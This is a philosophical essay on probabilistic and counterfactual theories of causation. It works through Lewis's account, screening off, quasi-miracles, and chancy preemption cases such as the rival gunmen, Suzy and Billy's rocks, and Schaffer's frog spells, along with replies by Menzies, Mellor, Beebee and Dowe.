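Barometers are a problem for the view that a cause is an event that raises the conditional probability of its effect. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 days have low pressure. The barometer falls on 90% of the low-pressure days and 10% of the others. Storms follow on 80% of the low-pressure days and 10% of the others, whether or not the barometer falls.

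| Pressure | Barometer | Days | Days with storms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Falls | 180 | 144 | 80% |
| Low | Does not fall | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Normal | Falls | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Normal | Does not fall | 720 | 72 | 10% |

A storm follows on 152 of the 260 days when the barometer falls (58 per cent) and on 88 of the other 740 (12 per cent). The falling barometer therefore causes storms by the simplest theory, but not by Lewis's comparison. On a low-pressure day when the barometer falls, the chance of a storm is 80 per cent. If the barometer had stuck, the chance would have been the same, because the pressure would still have been low.

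The best-known early attempts to explain causation in terms of probability are those of Hans Reichenbach, I. J. Good and Patrick Suppes. Reichenbach's theory appeared posthumously in 1956, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), Suppes independently reached an equivalent definition in 1970. On their definition, an earlier event C causes E if C makes E more probable and no event at or before the time of C "screens off" C from E. An event screens off C if, once we take that event into account, C makes no further difference to the probability of E. Low pressure screens off the barometer, as the equal shares in the table show. In 1961, Good proposed a numerical measure of how strongly one event tends to cause another. Reichenbach's and Suppes's definitions mostly serve claims about kinds of event, whereas Lewis wanted to know whether one particular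 event caused another, so he used the chances of single events. He disliked such chances but thought that some well-established scientific theories made no sense without them.

Screening off solves the barometer case, but a common cause can also hide a real cause. Suppose that smokers mostly live in the country, and that city air causes more lung cancer than smoking does. Smokers may then get less lung cancer than non-smokers overall. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright replied in 1979 that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every background situation, with the effect's other causes held fixed. Smoking raises the probability of lung cancer among country people and among city people when each group is considered separately. But Cartwright's condition uses the word "causes", so it cannot define causation, and she did not offer it as a definition. Lewis's counterfactuals hold the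 past fixed without needing a list of causes.

Lewis's other reason for preferring counterfactuals to conditional probabilities concerns causes that were bound to happen. Suppose the remote past and the laws had settled that someone would turn the dial, while the decay of the atoms remained a matter of chance. The probability that nobody turns the dial is then zero, so the probability of an explosion given that nobody turns it is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. The counterfactual still makes sense, because in the closest worlds where nobody turns the dial, a small miracle stops the hand and the chance of an explosion is 0.5 per cent.

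In a fully deterministic world, the absence of any actual cause would have probability zero, so the ratio that defines the probability of the effect given that absence would be undefined. A theory built on such ratios would therefore work only if determinism were false, and Lewis thought that was as bad as a theory that worked only if it were true. He wanted a single definition that works either way. His argument is strongest against the ratio definition, because mathematicians have other ways of defining probabilities conditional on events of probability zero, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes.

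### "It would have happened anyway"

Some philosophers think that an event that raises the chance of another is only probably its cause. Suppose that e had an 88 per cent chance with c and would have had a 3 per cent chance without it. Most likely, they argue, e would not have happened without c, which makes c a cause. But there is a 3 per cent probability that e would have happened anyway, in which case c was not a cause, and nobody can tell which case is the actual one.

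Lewis replies that this presupposes a fact about what would have happened without c. The laws and the past can't settle it, because together they give e only a chance of happening. Later history settles that e happened, but we can't hold later events fixed when we consider worlds without c. If we could, we could argue that a window would have broken without the stone because it did break. The fact would therefore have to be something beyond the world's history, laws and chances, and Lewis thinks one intuition is too weak a reason to believe in it.

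Lewis also suspects that people who have the intuition have not really accepted that the case involves chance. They would be right if the chance were counterfeit, as with a roulette wheel in a deterministic world. The details of the past that settle the outcome would then have been there without c, and his 1973 definition would apply. Robert Stalnaker also holds that either "e would have occurred" or "e would not have occurred" must be true, but without appealing to a hidden fact. In his view, our language leaves open which of several equally close worlds to consult, and one of the two is true whichever we choose.

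Lewis grants that others have had weightier reasons for accepting such facts. Some theologians held that God must know what free creatures would do in any situation, and some physicists have derived Bell's theorem from the assumption that measurements nobody made would have had definite results. Some theories of chancy causation also accept such facts.

The reply is harder to accept when c did not affect the relevant later event. Suppose the counter registered fourteen clicks. The low setting needed only twelve, and the dial has no effect on radioactive decay, so it is natural to say that the bomb would have exploded anyway. This judgment relies on no hidden fact, since the clicks are on record. But the clicks came after someone turned the dial, so by Lewis's rule they do not carry over to the worlds where it stayed low, and the turn still counts as a cause. People reason in the same natural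 way when they tell someone who turned down a bet on a chancy coin, "You would have won." Holding fixed every later event that c did not affect would give the natural answer, but "affect" is a causal word, and Lewis was trying to explain causation by counterfactuals.

### Closeness when the laws are chancy

Lewis's definition also depends on which worlds without c are closest to the actual world. In 1979 he had proposed four criteria for closeness, in order of importance.

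1. Avoid big, widespread violations of the actual laws.
2. Maximise the region of space and time that matches the actual world perfectly.
3. Avoid even small, local violations.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity.

If the laws are deterministic, a world that has departed from actual history can match it again only through a big violation of law, because even a small event leaves many traces that would have to be erased. If the laws are chancy, it might match again by accident. Williams imagines walking along a cliff one day and playing football the next. In some possible worlds he jumps, and then a string of quantum accidents returns everything to exactly its actual state without violating any law. These worlds match the actual one far better than worlds where he lies dead, so Lewis's ranking implies that if he had jumped, he would have played football the next day.

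The chance-based definition can handle some freak events. A dropped plate has a minute chance of flying off sideways, but even in a world where it does, its chance of falling was very high just after someone dropped it. Accidents that bring a world back to actual history are a more serious problem. If nobody had turned the dial, a quantum accident might have moved it to high at once. Worlds where that happens would be the closest, and the chance of an explosion in them would be 88 per cent, so turning the dial would not count as a cause.

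Lewis's remedy was the "quasi-miracle", a lawful but remarkable coincidence in which chance outcomes seem coordinated. Quasi-miracles make a world less similar to the actual one, much as real miracles do. They must be remarkable, not merely improbable, because any exact sequence of fair coin tosses is as improbable as all heads. Percival (1999) argued in *A note on Lewis on counterfactual dependence in a chancy world* that the remedy fails even for Lewis's main test case, the claim that if Nixon had pressed the button there would have been a nuclear holocaust.

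John Hawthorne gave further counterexamples in 2005. Suppose that a monkey's brain is in a state that gives it a 20 per cent chance of typing a readable dissertation. Each possible dissertation, specified keystroke by keystroke, is remarkable and very improbable, so it counts as a quasi-miracle. Lewis then has to say that the monkey would type junk, despite that chance. Or suppose that people toss ten million fair coins twenty times each. Twenty heads in a row is remarkable, so Lewis would say of each coin that it would not land heads every time. It follows that no coin would, although some almost certainly would. Hájek adds that the theory builds the gambler's fallacy into counterfactuals. If twenty heads in a row would be a quasi-miracle and nineteen would not, a coin that had landed heads nineteen times would land tails next.

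Williams uses atypicality instead of remarkableness. A world is typical, by the standards of its chancy laws, if it has the simple properties that those laws make highly probable, such as roughly equal numbers of heads and tails in a long run of fair tosses. He takes typicality to be an objective kind of randomness that does not depend on what surprises people. In priorities 1 and 3, he replaces violations of law with atypicality. If a monkey has a one in five chance of typing a dissertation, a world where it does so can be typical, and so can a world with a few runs of twenty heads among ten million coins. But if someone tossed a single coin a million times and nobody tossed any others, it would not land heads every time, because a world where it did would be atypical.

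A difficulty remains if the world contains infinitely many tosses anyway. Runs of a million heads are then bound to occur somewhere, and a world with such a run here is as typical as one with the run elsewhere. Williams answers that atypical events count for more when they happen at the place the speaker has in mind. This makes the closeness of worlds depend partly on the speaker's context, which is awkward for a theory of causation, because whether the dial caused the explosion should not depend on who is talking about it.

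Dylan Dodd criticises both remedies in *Quasi-miracles, typicality, and counterfactuals* (2011). He concludes that either it is false that a fair coin tossed a million times would not land heads every time, or this claim is compatible with the claim that the coin might land heads every time. Lewis's semantics makes the two claims contradictory. Williams (2010), in *Chancy counterfactuals, redux*, replies that Dodd's odd results are instances of a more general oddity that arises whenever one treats vagueness with classical logic.

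Hájek objects to priority 2, which Williams keeps. Suppose that a tritium atom did not decay last year. By priority 2, the closest worlds where it did are those that match the actual world for as long as possible, so if it had decayed, it would have done so in the last second of the year. But given that it decayed at some time that year, the chance that it did so in the last second is about one in thirty million, lower than for any other second. Hájek would stop ranking worlds by similarity and base counterfactuals on conditional chances. If those chances are ratios, however, they have no value when the supposition has probability zero, which was Lewis's objection to conditional probabilities.

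## Preemption when each process has only a chance of working

Even if philosophers settled which worlds are closest when the laws are chancy, so that it was always clear what an event's chance would have been without some earlier event, Lewis's definition would still go wrong in cases with a backup. In *Postscripts to "Causation"*, Lewis mentions that there might be probabilistic cases of redundancy but sets them aside as a complication. He thinks it is easy to explain why a preempted backup is not a cause: the effect does not depend on it. McCluskey's death does not depend on Barzini's order if Sonny always obeys and never misses. But if Sonny might fail, Barzini's order raises the chance of McCluskey's death by putting a second don after him.

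### The two orders with chances

Fenton-Glynn gives a version of the case with specific probabilities. Corleone's gunman, Sonny, again arrives before Barzini's gunman, Turk. If Sonny is given the order, he has a 0.9 chance of shooting, and if he shoots, he has a 0.5 chance of killing McCluskey. Turk will have an opportunity only if Sonny does not shoot, because even if Sonny missed, the police would rush McCluskey to safety. With an opportunity, Turk has a 0.9 chance of shooting and, if he shoots, a 0.9 chance of killing McCluskey. To simplify the calculations, Fenton-Glynn treats every other chance as negligible, including the chance that McCluskey dies of something else. Both dons give their orders. Sonny shoots and kills McCluskey, and Turk arrives too late to do anything.

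With both orders in place, McCluskey can die in two ways. Sonny may shoot and kill him, which has a chance of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Or Sonny may not shoot and Turk may then shoot and kill him, which has a chance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. If Corleone had given no order, Turk would certainly have had his opportunity, and the chance of McCluskey's death would have been 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

| Orders | Chance that Sonny kills | Chance that Turk kills | Chance of death |
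|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.45 | 0.081 | 0.531 |
| Barzini's only | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Corleone's only | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

Corleone's order caused McCluskey's death even though it lowered the chance of his death from 0.81 to 0.531. It lowered the chance because Turk is a much better assassin than Sonny, who would probably fail and spoil Turk's opportunity. Barzini's order raised the chance from 0.45 to 0.531, because one time in ten Sonny would not have shot, but it did not cause the death.

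Lewis's definition handles Corleone's order better than one would expect from these figures. The death does not depend directly on the order, but a chain of dependence may connect them. Sonny's pulling the trigger looks like the natural middle event, and it does depend on the order, but the death does not depend on it. Just after Sonny fires, McCluskey's chance of dying is 0.5. If Sonny had held fire, Turk would have had his opportunity and the chance would have been 0.81. Sonny's pulling the trigger comes too early to complete the chain, as A's did in the case of the two assassins.

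Sonny's bullet in flight can serve as the intermediate event in a chain from Corleone's order to McCluskey's death. Without the order, there would have been almost no chance of that bullet being in the air. If the past had been the same but the bullet had not been in the air, Sonny would still have pulled the trigger and the police would still have rushed McCluskey away. Turk would have had no opportunity to kill him, so McCluskey would almost certainly have lived. Each event in the chain makes the next much more likely, so Corleone's order is a cause of the death even though it made the death less likely.

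Chains cannot help with Barzini's order, because the problem is that the order wrongly counts as a cause, and chains can only add causes. Lewis writes that a big enough rise in the chance of an event "implies outright" causation, so later events cannot disqualify a candidate that raised the chance enough. With these numbers, though, Lewis can deny that the order was a cause. He requires that the chance would have been much lower without it, and here the chance would have been 0.45 instead of 0.531.

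### How much is "much less"?

That solution fails if Sonny is less obedient. In the table below, his chance of shooting on Corleone's order varies and everything else stays the same. Suppose that in each row both dons give their orders, and Sonny shoots and kills McCluskey.

| Chance that Sonny shoots | Chance of death with both orders | Without Corleone's | Without Barzini's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
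| 0.5 | 0.655 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.779 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.807 | 0.81 | 0.005 |

When Sonny has a 0.1 chance of shooting, Barzini's order raises the chance of death more than fifteenfold, from 0.05 to 0.779. Lewis counts a tenfold difference as large enough, so Barzini's order is a cause on his definition, even though Turk never fired.

Requiring a larger factor doesn't solve the problem, because Sonny's chance of shooting can be as small as one likes. In the last row the factor is about 160. To always exclude Barzini's order, we would have to require that the effect would have had no chance at all without the cause. That is dependence as Lewis defined it in 1973, and it also excludes the dial that made the bomb more likely to explode.

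### The two throws with chances

A chain of dependence linked Sonny's shot to McCluskey's death because the shot ended Turk's opportunity while the bullet was still in the air. But when Suzy and Billy throw their rocks, nothing stops Billy's rock before the bottle shatters.

Suppose that Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first and has a 0.5 chance of breaking it. Billy's rock has a 0.9 chance if the bottle is still there, and neither throw affects the other's chance of success. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle. The bottle survives only if both rocks fail, which has a chance of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the chance of a shattering was 0.95. It would have been 0.9 if Suzy hadn't thrown and 0.5 if Billy hadn't.

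By Lewis's comparison, Suzy's throw made little difference to the chance of a shattering. No chain of dependence makes it a cause either. Even when her rock is a centimetre from the glass and bound to break it, the chance of a shattering is 1, and without her rock there it would still have been 0.9, because Billy's is right behind. But Billy's throw nearly doubled the chance. One could require a larger increase, in which case neither throw was a cause. But if Suzy's chance of success is only 0.1, Billy's throw raises the chance of a shattering from 0.1 to 0.91. On Lewis's definition, his throw then easily counts as a cause and hers does not, even though her rock broke the bottle.

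This case is worse for Lewis than the two orders, because his definition counts the backup as a cause and leaves out the actual cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he recognized the problem that Billy's throw poses for his account but never solved it.

### Fizzling

Turk's process failed because Sonny's shot interrupted it. But a chancy process can also fail without being interrupted, which Jonathan Schaffer calls fizzling. Fenton-Glynn describes a variant with the same orders and chances but a different outcome. Sonny does not shoot, and neither does Turk when he has the opportunity. The chance that neither would shoot was 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. McCluskey then dies of an unrelated and very improbable heart attack, so neither order caused his death.

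In another variation, Sonny does not shoot, and Turk shoots and kills McCluskey. Barzini's order, not Corleone's, is then the cause. So the same two orders can be followed by at least three sequences of events.

| What followed the two orders | Was Corleone's order a cause? | Was Barzini's order a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Sonny shot and killed McCluskey | Yes | No |
| Sonny did not shoot, and Turk shot and killed McCluskey | No | Yes |
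| Neither shot, and McCluskey had a heart attack | No | No |

Just after the orders, the chance of McCluskey's death was 0.531 in all three histories. The chances it would have had without Barzini's order and without Corleone's were also the same in all three. A definition based only on those chances would therefore give the same two verdicts in every row, and could be right in at most one. A correct definition must also take account of what happened afterwards. Lewis's definition does this through chains of dependence, which is why it separates the first row from the third in Corleone's case. But on his definition later events can only add causes, not rule them out. If Sonny's chance of shooting was 0.1, the death depended on Barzini's order in all three rows, so the order counts as a cause in each.

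An event can raise the chance of an effect without causing it, even when no two processes compete to produce the effect. Beebee (1998), in *Do causes raise the chances of effects?*, gives an example in which one person poisons the victim's soup and another poisons his coffee. The victim lets a chancy coin toss decide which to have, drinks the coffee and dies. Poisoning the soup raised the chance of his death from 0.5 to 1, but it did not cause his death because he never ate the soup.

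### Surgery and a golf ball

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who is very likely to have a heart attack. A doctor performs drastic surgery, which greatly reduces the risk, but the surgery itself gives the patient a heart attack. Suppose the risk without surgery is 0.8. The surgery cuts the underlying risk to 0.02, but it also has a 0.1 chance of leaving a clot, which causes an attack half the time. If the two risks are independent, the total risk after surgery is about 0.07.

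A clot forms and the patient has the attack. The surgery caused the attack even though it made an attack less than a tenth as likely. Lewis can reach this answer by tracing a chain from the surgery to the clot to the attack. Without the surgery, the clot would have had no chance of forming. Once the surgery is over, the chance of an attack is 0.51 with the clot and would have been 0.02 without it.

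People are less sure about an example that Deborah Rosen introduced in 1978. A golfer's ball is heading for the cup when a squirrel kicks it away, but the ball bounces off a tree branch and drops into the cup. The kick made a hole-in-one much less likely. Beebee found philosophers divided over whether it was also a cause. Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober said in 1983 that it was. David Papineau said in 1986 that it was not, since the ball went in despite the kick, and by 1991 Eells agreed with him. Peter Menzies thought that the kick was a cause and that the ball also went in despite it.

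On Lewis's definition the kick is a cause, by way of the ball's flight towards the branch. If the ball had not been flying that way, it would already have been off its course to the cup and would have had almost no chance of going in. Lewis's own example, in which a switch turns off a reliable system and starts an unreliable one, has the same structure. But people readily see the unreliable system as producing the effect, whereas a lucky bounce off a tree seems like an accident that happened to a misdirected ball.

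### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Corleone's order, Suzy's bad throw and the surgery suggest that an event can be a cause without raising the chance of its effect, or without raising it much. Barzini's order, Billy's throw and the poisoned soup suggest that an event can raise the chance of something that happens without causing it.

Lewis's chains of dependence allow for causation without direct dependence, and they handle every case above except Suzy's throw. They don't help when an event depends on something that didn't cause it, because a single step of dependence is already a chain. Menzies (1989), in *Probabilistic Causation and Causal Processes*, attacked the theory on this point. He argued that cases of preemption are counterexamples to it, and that they seem to show that a cause usually needs an unbroken causal process connecting it to its effect. He built his own theory on that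 basis within Lewis's framework, and returned to the problem in 1996.

This failure does not arise under determinism. There, a backup hides the effect's dependence on its real cause, so a simple counterfactual theory finds too few causes, but nobody mistakes the backup for a cause on the ground that the effect depends on it. Fenton-Glynn notes that counterfactual dependence is arguably sufficient for causation when the laws are deterministic. When the processes are chancy, the backup still hides the effect's dependence on its real cause, but the effect's probability also depends on the backup. Adding chains of dependence, or making any other repair that only finds more causes, therefore solves only half the problem. Fenton-Glynn cites Hitchcock's *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?* (2004) on the difficulty that the two failures create for existing analyses of chancy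 causation. Fenton-Glynn's own solution, which holds Turk's inaction fixed, is meant to deal with both.

Someone who wants to keep the simple link between causing an event and raising its chance could instead dispute the cases.

### Describing the effect more finely

Barzini's order raised the chance that McCluskey would die that day, but if Turk could only have shot later, it did not raise the chance that he would die at the moment he did. That chance was 0.45 with or without Barzini's order, and would have been almost zero without Corleone's. Similarly, the chance that the bottle would shatter at the moment Suzy's rock arrived was 0.5 with or without Billy, and would have been zero without Suzy. In the case where both gunmen failed to shoot, one can fairly say that McCluskey's death by heart attack was a different event from a death by shooting, so neither order raised its chance.

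All these answers are right, and for the heart attack the reply needs only an ordinary sense of when two deaths are different. But for Suzy and Billy it needs a standard strict enough to distinguish shatterings separated only by the short time between the rocks' arrivals, and Lewis's objection to strict standards applies here too. Under such a standard, Boddie's big dinner counts as a cause of his death because it made him more likely to die at exactly the minute he did.

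Lewis adds that the backup may affect the time or manner of the effect. Suppose Turk's car delays the parade by a minute on the way to the ground, so Sonny shoots McCluskey at 12:01 instead of noon. A death at 12:01 had a chance of 0.45 with Barzini's order and almost none without it. The more exactly one describes the death, the more clearly Barzini's order counts as one of its causes, even though it only delayed a shooting that Corleone had arranged.

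One might instead describe the effect by its origin, as McCluskey's death from Sonny's bullet. Peter van Inwagen has argued that an event could not have had causes other than the ones it had, which would justify this description. Lewis objects that on this view it would be trivially true that an effect would not have occurred without its cause. He also finds the view implausible, because people can consider different hypotheses about what caused the same event. A detective can wonder whether Sonny or Turk caused McCluskey's death while thinking of a single death. Defining causation in terms of which bullet the victim died from is also circular, because "died from" already means that the bullet caused the death.

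Describing the effect in more detail does not help in a case from Schaffer's *Overlappings* (2000). Merlin casts a spell that has a 0.5 chance of turning the king and the prince into frogs. Morgana casts one that has an independent 0.5 chance of turning the prince and the queen into frogs. The king and the prince turn into frogs and the queen does not, so Merlin's spell changed the prince and Morgana's failed. Yet each spell raised the prince's chance of becoming a frog equally, from 0.5 with the other spell alone to 0.75 with both. The prince would have changed at the same time and in the same way whichever spell had worked, so the evidence about which one did comes from the king and queen. There are also no intermediate events between the spell and the transformation for an analysis to use.

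The case is simpler with magic but does not need it. In Lewis's example, the newspaper would have run the headline "Airline bomb disaster" on the same page of the same edition whichever of the two bombs had exploded.

### Accepting the backup as a cause

A bolder reply is that Barzini's order was a cause. Lewis was willing to let a good theory decide cases where common sense is unclear, or that are too far-fetched for us to trust it. One might add that causing a chance outcome is just making it more likely. Lewis said something close to this when he denied that there is a hidden fact about whether an event would have happened anyway.

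But he thought preemption was a clear case. He writes that the preempting cause is a cause and the backup is not, and he thinks any analysis with a different result is in serious difficulty. It is hard to see why Sonny's being an unreliable gunman should make the matter less clear, given that he shot and Turk did not. Nor does anyone need a hidden fact to deny that Barzini's order caused McCluskey's death, since Turk's never having fired is as public a fact as the death itself.

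In every row of the table of Sonny's chances, two dons give orders, Sonny fires one shot, McCluskey dies and Turk arrives too late. But if raising the chance by a large factor is enough for causation, Barzini caused the death when Sonny was unlikely to obey and did not cause it when Sonny was likely to. Defenders of the reply would also have to explain, then, why Barzini's part in the killing should depend on how likely Sonny was to disobey, even though he obeyed.

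The reply has some appeal because Barzini's order did matter to McCluskey's prospects, so it seems wrong to call the order irrelevant. Fenton-Glynn provides a way to say this without calling the order a cause. He suspects that people use "relevant" more loosely than "cause", and that they can call an event relevant to an outcome simply because it raised the outcome's probability. In this sense an event can be relevant to an outcome that never happens, although it can't cause one. The same looseness may explain Menzies's view of the golf ball. "Despite the kick" can mean that the kick lowered the chance of a hole-in-one, which is compatible with the kick having caused it.

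### Denying that causes can lower the chance

The remaining reply is that Corleone's order, the surgery and the squirrel's kick were not causes. The Cambridge philosopher Hugh Mellor argued generally in *The Facts of Causation* (1995) that causes must raise the chances of their effects. Causes are evidence for their effects, explain them and are means of bringing them about, and Mellor argued that an event can do any of these only if it raises the effect's chance. Beebee replied to him on all three points.

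Mellor held that a spark is evidence for an explosion only if the explosion would have been less likely without it. Beebee replies that effects are also evidence for their causes, yet no counterfactual theorist thinks an effect raises the chance of its cause. A burnt-out building is evidence of a fire, but the fire would have been just as likely, judged without backtracking, if the building had somehow not burnt. So evidence for something need not raise its chance in the sense that matters for causation. Conditional probability is different because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if A raises the conditional probability of B, then B also raises that of A.

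Mellor held that an explanation narrows the gap between what is so and what had to be so, and that a cause can do this only by making its effect more probable. He says nobody would explain Bill's cancer by his smoking if they thought he would have been more likely to get it without smoking. Beebee points to other theories of explanation. Lewis holds that to explain an event is to give information about its causes, so if a cause can lower the chance of its effect, an explanation can cite something that lowered that chance. Wesley Salmon holds that an explanation must cite factors that make a difference to the probability, in either direction. Anyone who denies that the kick caused the hole-in-one will no doubt also deny that the kick explains it, but then their judgment about explanation is not independent evidence about causes.

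Mellor thought the connection between causes and means was the core of the idea of a cause. He defined a means by decision theory. Roughly, an act with no value in itself is a means to an end just when performing it makes the agent better off on average with respect to that end, which turns out to be just when the act raises the chance of the end. Beebee imagines a climber who wants to get off an exposed summit and picks the most dangerous route down. She would otherwise have taken a safer one, so her choice lowered her chance of reaching the bottom, but she reaches it. It seems perverse to deny that climbing down that route was her means of getting there. The definition also makes poisoning the soup a means to the death of a man who drank the coffee instead. So Mellor cannot keep both his definition and his claim that causation is what connects means with ends.

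Beebee concludes that common sense has no settled view on the squirrel and that a theory of causation may have to give up some intuitions. That seems right about the squirrel but much less plausible for Corleone, whose gunman shot McCluskey dead on his instructions. Few people would say that McCluskey died despite the order. Mellor's principle also doesn't rule out Barzini's order as a cause because, as Beebee notes, Mellor takes raising the chance to be necessary for causation but not sufficient. He would need a further condition to rule it out, and then neither don's order would be a cause of the death.

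## Requiring a completed process from cause to effect

Barzini's order and Billy's throw each made the effect more likely, but Turk never fired and Billy's rock never touched the bottle, so the process each one started never reached the effect. Several theories of chancy causation therefore require a completed process from cause to effect. They disagree about what counts as such a process, which is hard to describe without already using the idea of a cause.

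### Copies in simpler surroundings

In 1986 Lewis suggested a way to count Suzy's throw as a cause under determinism. Her throw, her rock's flight and the shattering are exactly alike whether or not Billy is there. Whether these events form a causal process seems to depend only on the events themselves and the laws, so if they form one without Billy, they also form one with him. Lewis thought intuitions of this kind often got in the way of good theories, but he saw a slight presumption in favour of respecting them.

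Lewis named the resulting relation quasi-dependence. By a process he meant any course of events, whether or not its parts are causally connected. Suppose a process begins with c and ends with e. Exactly similar processes can occur under the same laws in other surroundings, and if the last event depends on the first in the great majority of these surroundings, then e quasi-depends on c. Each step in a causal chain may now be one of either dependence or quasi-dependence. Lewis kept the chains because John Etchemendy had pointed out that the laws might never allow a preempting cause to occur without its backup. The last event would then not depend on the first in any copy of the process, but a later event on the main route might still be possible without the backup, and it can serve as a middle link.

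Quasi-dependence also applies to chances. With Billy's more accurate rock behind hers, Suzy's throw raises the chance of a shattering only from 0.9 to 0.95. In a copy of the process without Billy, her throw would raise the chance from 0 to 0.5, so the shattering quasi-depends on it.

That corrects only one of the two errors in Lewis's treatment of chancy preemption. Billy's throw and Barzini's order still count as causes whenever they raise the chance of the effect by a large factor. Schaffer points out that Lewis's revisions only add causes, so they cannot rule these out.

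Making quasi-dependence a requirement would not rule out Barzini's order as a cause either, if only the first and last events mattered. A copy of the order, Turk's drive and McCluskey's death could occur in surroundings without Sonny, where Turk happens not to fire and a stray bullet kills McCluskey. Just after the order, McCluskey's chance of dying is about 0.81, and without the order it would have been almost zero, so the order makes a great difference there too. There is no sign that Turk is only a backup until he has lost his opportunity.

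### A link at every moment

Menzies's 1989 theory defines causation in terms of unbroken processes, as Dowe (1999) describes in *The Conserved Quantity Theory of Causation and Chance Raising*. An unbroken process runs from c to e if, whichever moments one picks between them, there are events at those moments that form a chain from c to e, each making the next much more likely. The event c causes e if one such process, or several end to end, leads from c to e.

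Requiring a completed process rules out Barzini's order as a cause of McCluskey's death, because no event links the two at a moment when Sonny's bullet is in flight. Turk's presence near the parade depends on the order, but by then McCluskey's chance of dying is the same wherever Turk is. The death does depend on the bullet, but the bullet does not depend on the order.

Corleone's order counts as a cause of the death by way of the bullet in flight, as it did for Lewis, but only because Menzies allows processes to be joined in a chain. The death does not depend on Sonny's drive to the parade, since Turk would have had his opportunity if Sonny had stayed at home.

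The two throws are a harder case. Suzy's throw still lacks a last link, as it did on Lewis's theory, so it does not count as a cause. Whether Billy's throw counts as one depends on when the outcome stops being a matter of chance. If Suzy's rock becomes certain to shatter the bottle just before it does, Billy's rock makes no difference from then on, and the process from his throw is broken. But suppose the outcome remains a matter of chance until the bottle shatters, and Suzy's rock has a 0.1 chance of shattering it. At every earlier moment, the chance of a shattering is 0.91 with Billy's rock in the air and would be 0.1 without it, so an unbroken process runs from Billy's throw to the shattering, even though Suzy caused it.

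In other cases, nothing comes between cause and effect. An atom of lead-210 can become thallium-206 by way of mercury or bismuth. It takes the mercury route only about twice in a hundred million times, but mercury always goes on to become thallium, whereas bismuth does so only about five times in ten million. Suppose an atom decays to bismuth and then to thallium. The decay to bismuth led to the thallium, though without it the atom would have become mercury and then certainly thallium. Menzies can treat the bismuth atom's existence at some moment in between as a link. But Dowe supposes that time is discrete and that the bismuth decays at the very next moment. There is then no moment in between to supply a link, so the decay to bismuth no longer counts as a cause, merely because the next decay came sooner. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation*, Glynn (2011) lists among the drawbacks of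 the more sophisticated probabilistic theories that they exclude direct causes that do not raise the chance of their effects.

Schaffer's overlapping spells create the opposite problem, in which an event is directly linked to the effect but did not cause it. Morgana's spell failed, but it had directly raised the prince's chance of becoming a frog, so no missing step rules it out. Schaffer uses the case against Menzies, Mellor, Ellery Eells, Igal Kvart and Ned Hall, arguing that they all assume direct chance-raising is enough for causation and try to refine only the indirect kind.

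He also gives an example from physics. A box holds one atom of uranium-238 and one of radium-226. Later it holds a thorium atom, an alpha particle and the radium atom. Either original atom could have emitted the alpha particle, but uranium-238 decays into thorium and radium-226 into radon, so the uranium emitted it. The radium made an alpha particle more likely but did not cause this one.

In a simpler case, due to Michael Tooley, both spells are aimed at the prince alone. Tooley holds that one spell rather than the other may have transformed him, even if everything else in the world would be the same whichever spell it was. Defenders of chance-raising object that this begs the question against them, and Schaffer agrees. In Schaffer's own case, the king's transformation settles which spell worked, so no extra fact about causation is needed.

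### An intrinsic relation

Menzies's 1989 definition fails for Suzy because it tests each link in its actual surroundings, with Billy's rock in the air. In 1996 he addressed the problem of backups that raise the chance of the effect with a theory that avoids this weakness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as related to quasi-dependence. The new theory uses chance-raising only to identify causation, which it defines as the intrinsic relation that typically holds between two events when one raises the chance of the other. The definition works like "water is the stuff that typically fills lakes". Just as water can be in a bucket and a lake can be full of something else, causation can occur without chance-raising, and chance-raising can occur without causation.

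In *Chance-Changing Causal Processes*, Beebee (2004) quotes a 1998 passage that shows what attracted Menzies to intrinsic relations. In it, he drops sodium into acid and it explodes. Someone else may have been waiting to drop another piece if he had not, but that is "neither here nor there" to whether his act caused the explosion. On this view, Suzy's throw is related to the shattering just as it would have been without Billy. Billy's throw raised the chance of the shattering but lacks the relation that usually accompanies raising a chance. The same goes for the two orders, and no minimum increase in chance is needed.

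But the definition requires a single relation to fit the description. If most causes are linked to their effects by something physical, such as a transfer of energy, Merlin's spell has no such link to its effect. If different links accompany chance-raising in different cases, the definition doesn't pick out any one of them.

An example of Nancy Cartwright's, as extended by Beebee, also gives reason to doubt that causation is wholly intrinsic. Someone sprays a plant with a weedkiller that kills nine plants in ten. The plant sickens and loses its leaves, but it recovers and is healthy six months later. Nobody thinks that the spraying caused its survival. Beebee adds that if the plant had kept its leaves, it would have been highly susceptible to a fatal leaf disease. Losing its leaves now seems to have saved it. The same things happen inside the plant in both versions, so if these verdicts are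 right, whether the spraying caused the survival depends on a disease that the plant never caught.

### Physical processes and chances along a path

Cartwright's plant shows that a connection is not enough for causation, whatever the connection consists of. Dowe found that this problem affects his own theory of physical processes and similar theories by Wesley Salmon. On Salmon's version, a causal process is the path through space and time of an object that carries a conserved quantity, such as energy, momentum or charge. A causal interaction occurs where such paths meet and the objects exchange a conserved quantity. Processes and interactions join to form threads. In one of Dowe's examples, someone heats a cold room for an hour, someone else then opens the window, and the temperature falls to 2°C. A thread links the heating to the later temperature, but the heating did not make the room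 unbearably cold.

Requiring both a thread and a rise in the chance of the effect would exclude the heater and the weedkiller, but it would also wrongly exclude the decay to bismuth, which lowered the chance of thallium. Dowe instead divides the chance by path, much as one can divide the gravitational force on the moon into parts due to the earth and the sun. On his account, an event c causes e if a thread links them and c would raise the chance of e if that thread were the only path between them. The decay to bismuth meets this condition because the chance of thallium by the actual path is five in ten million, and it would be zero without that path.

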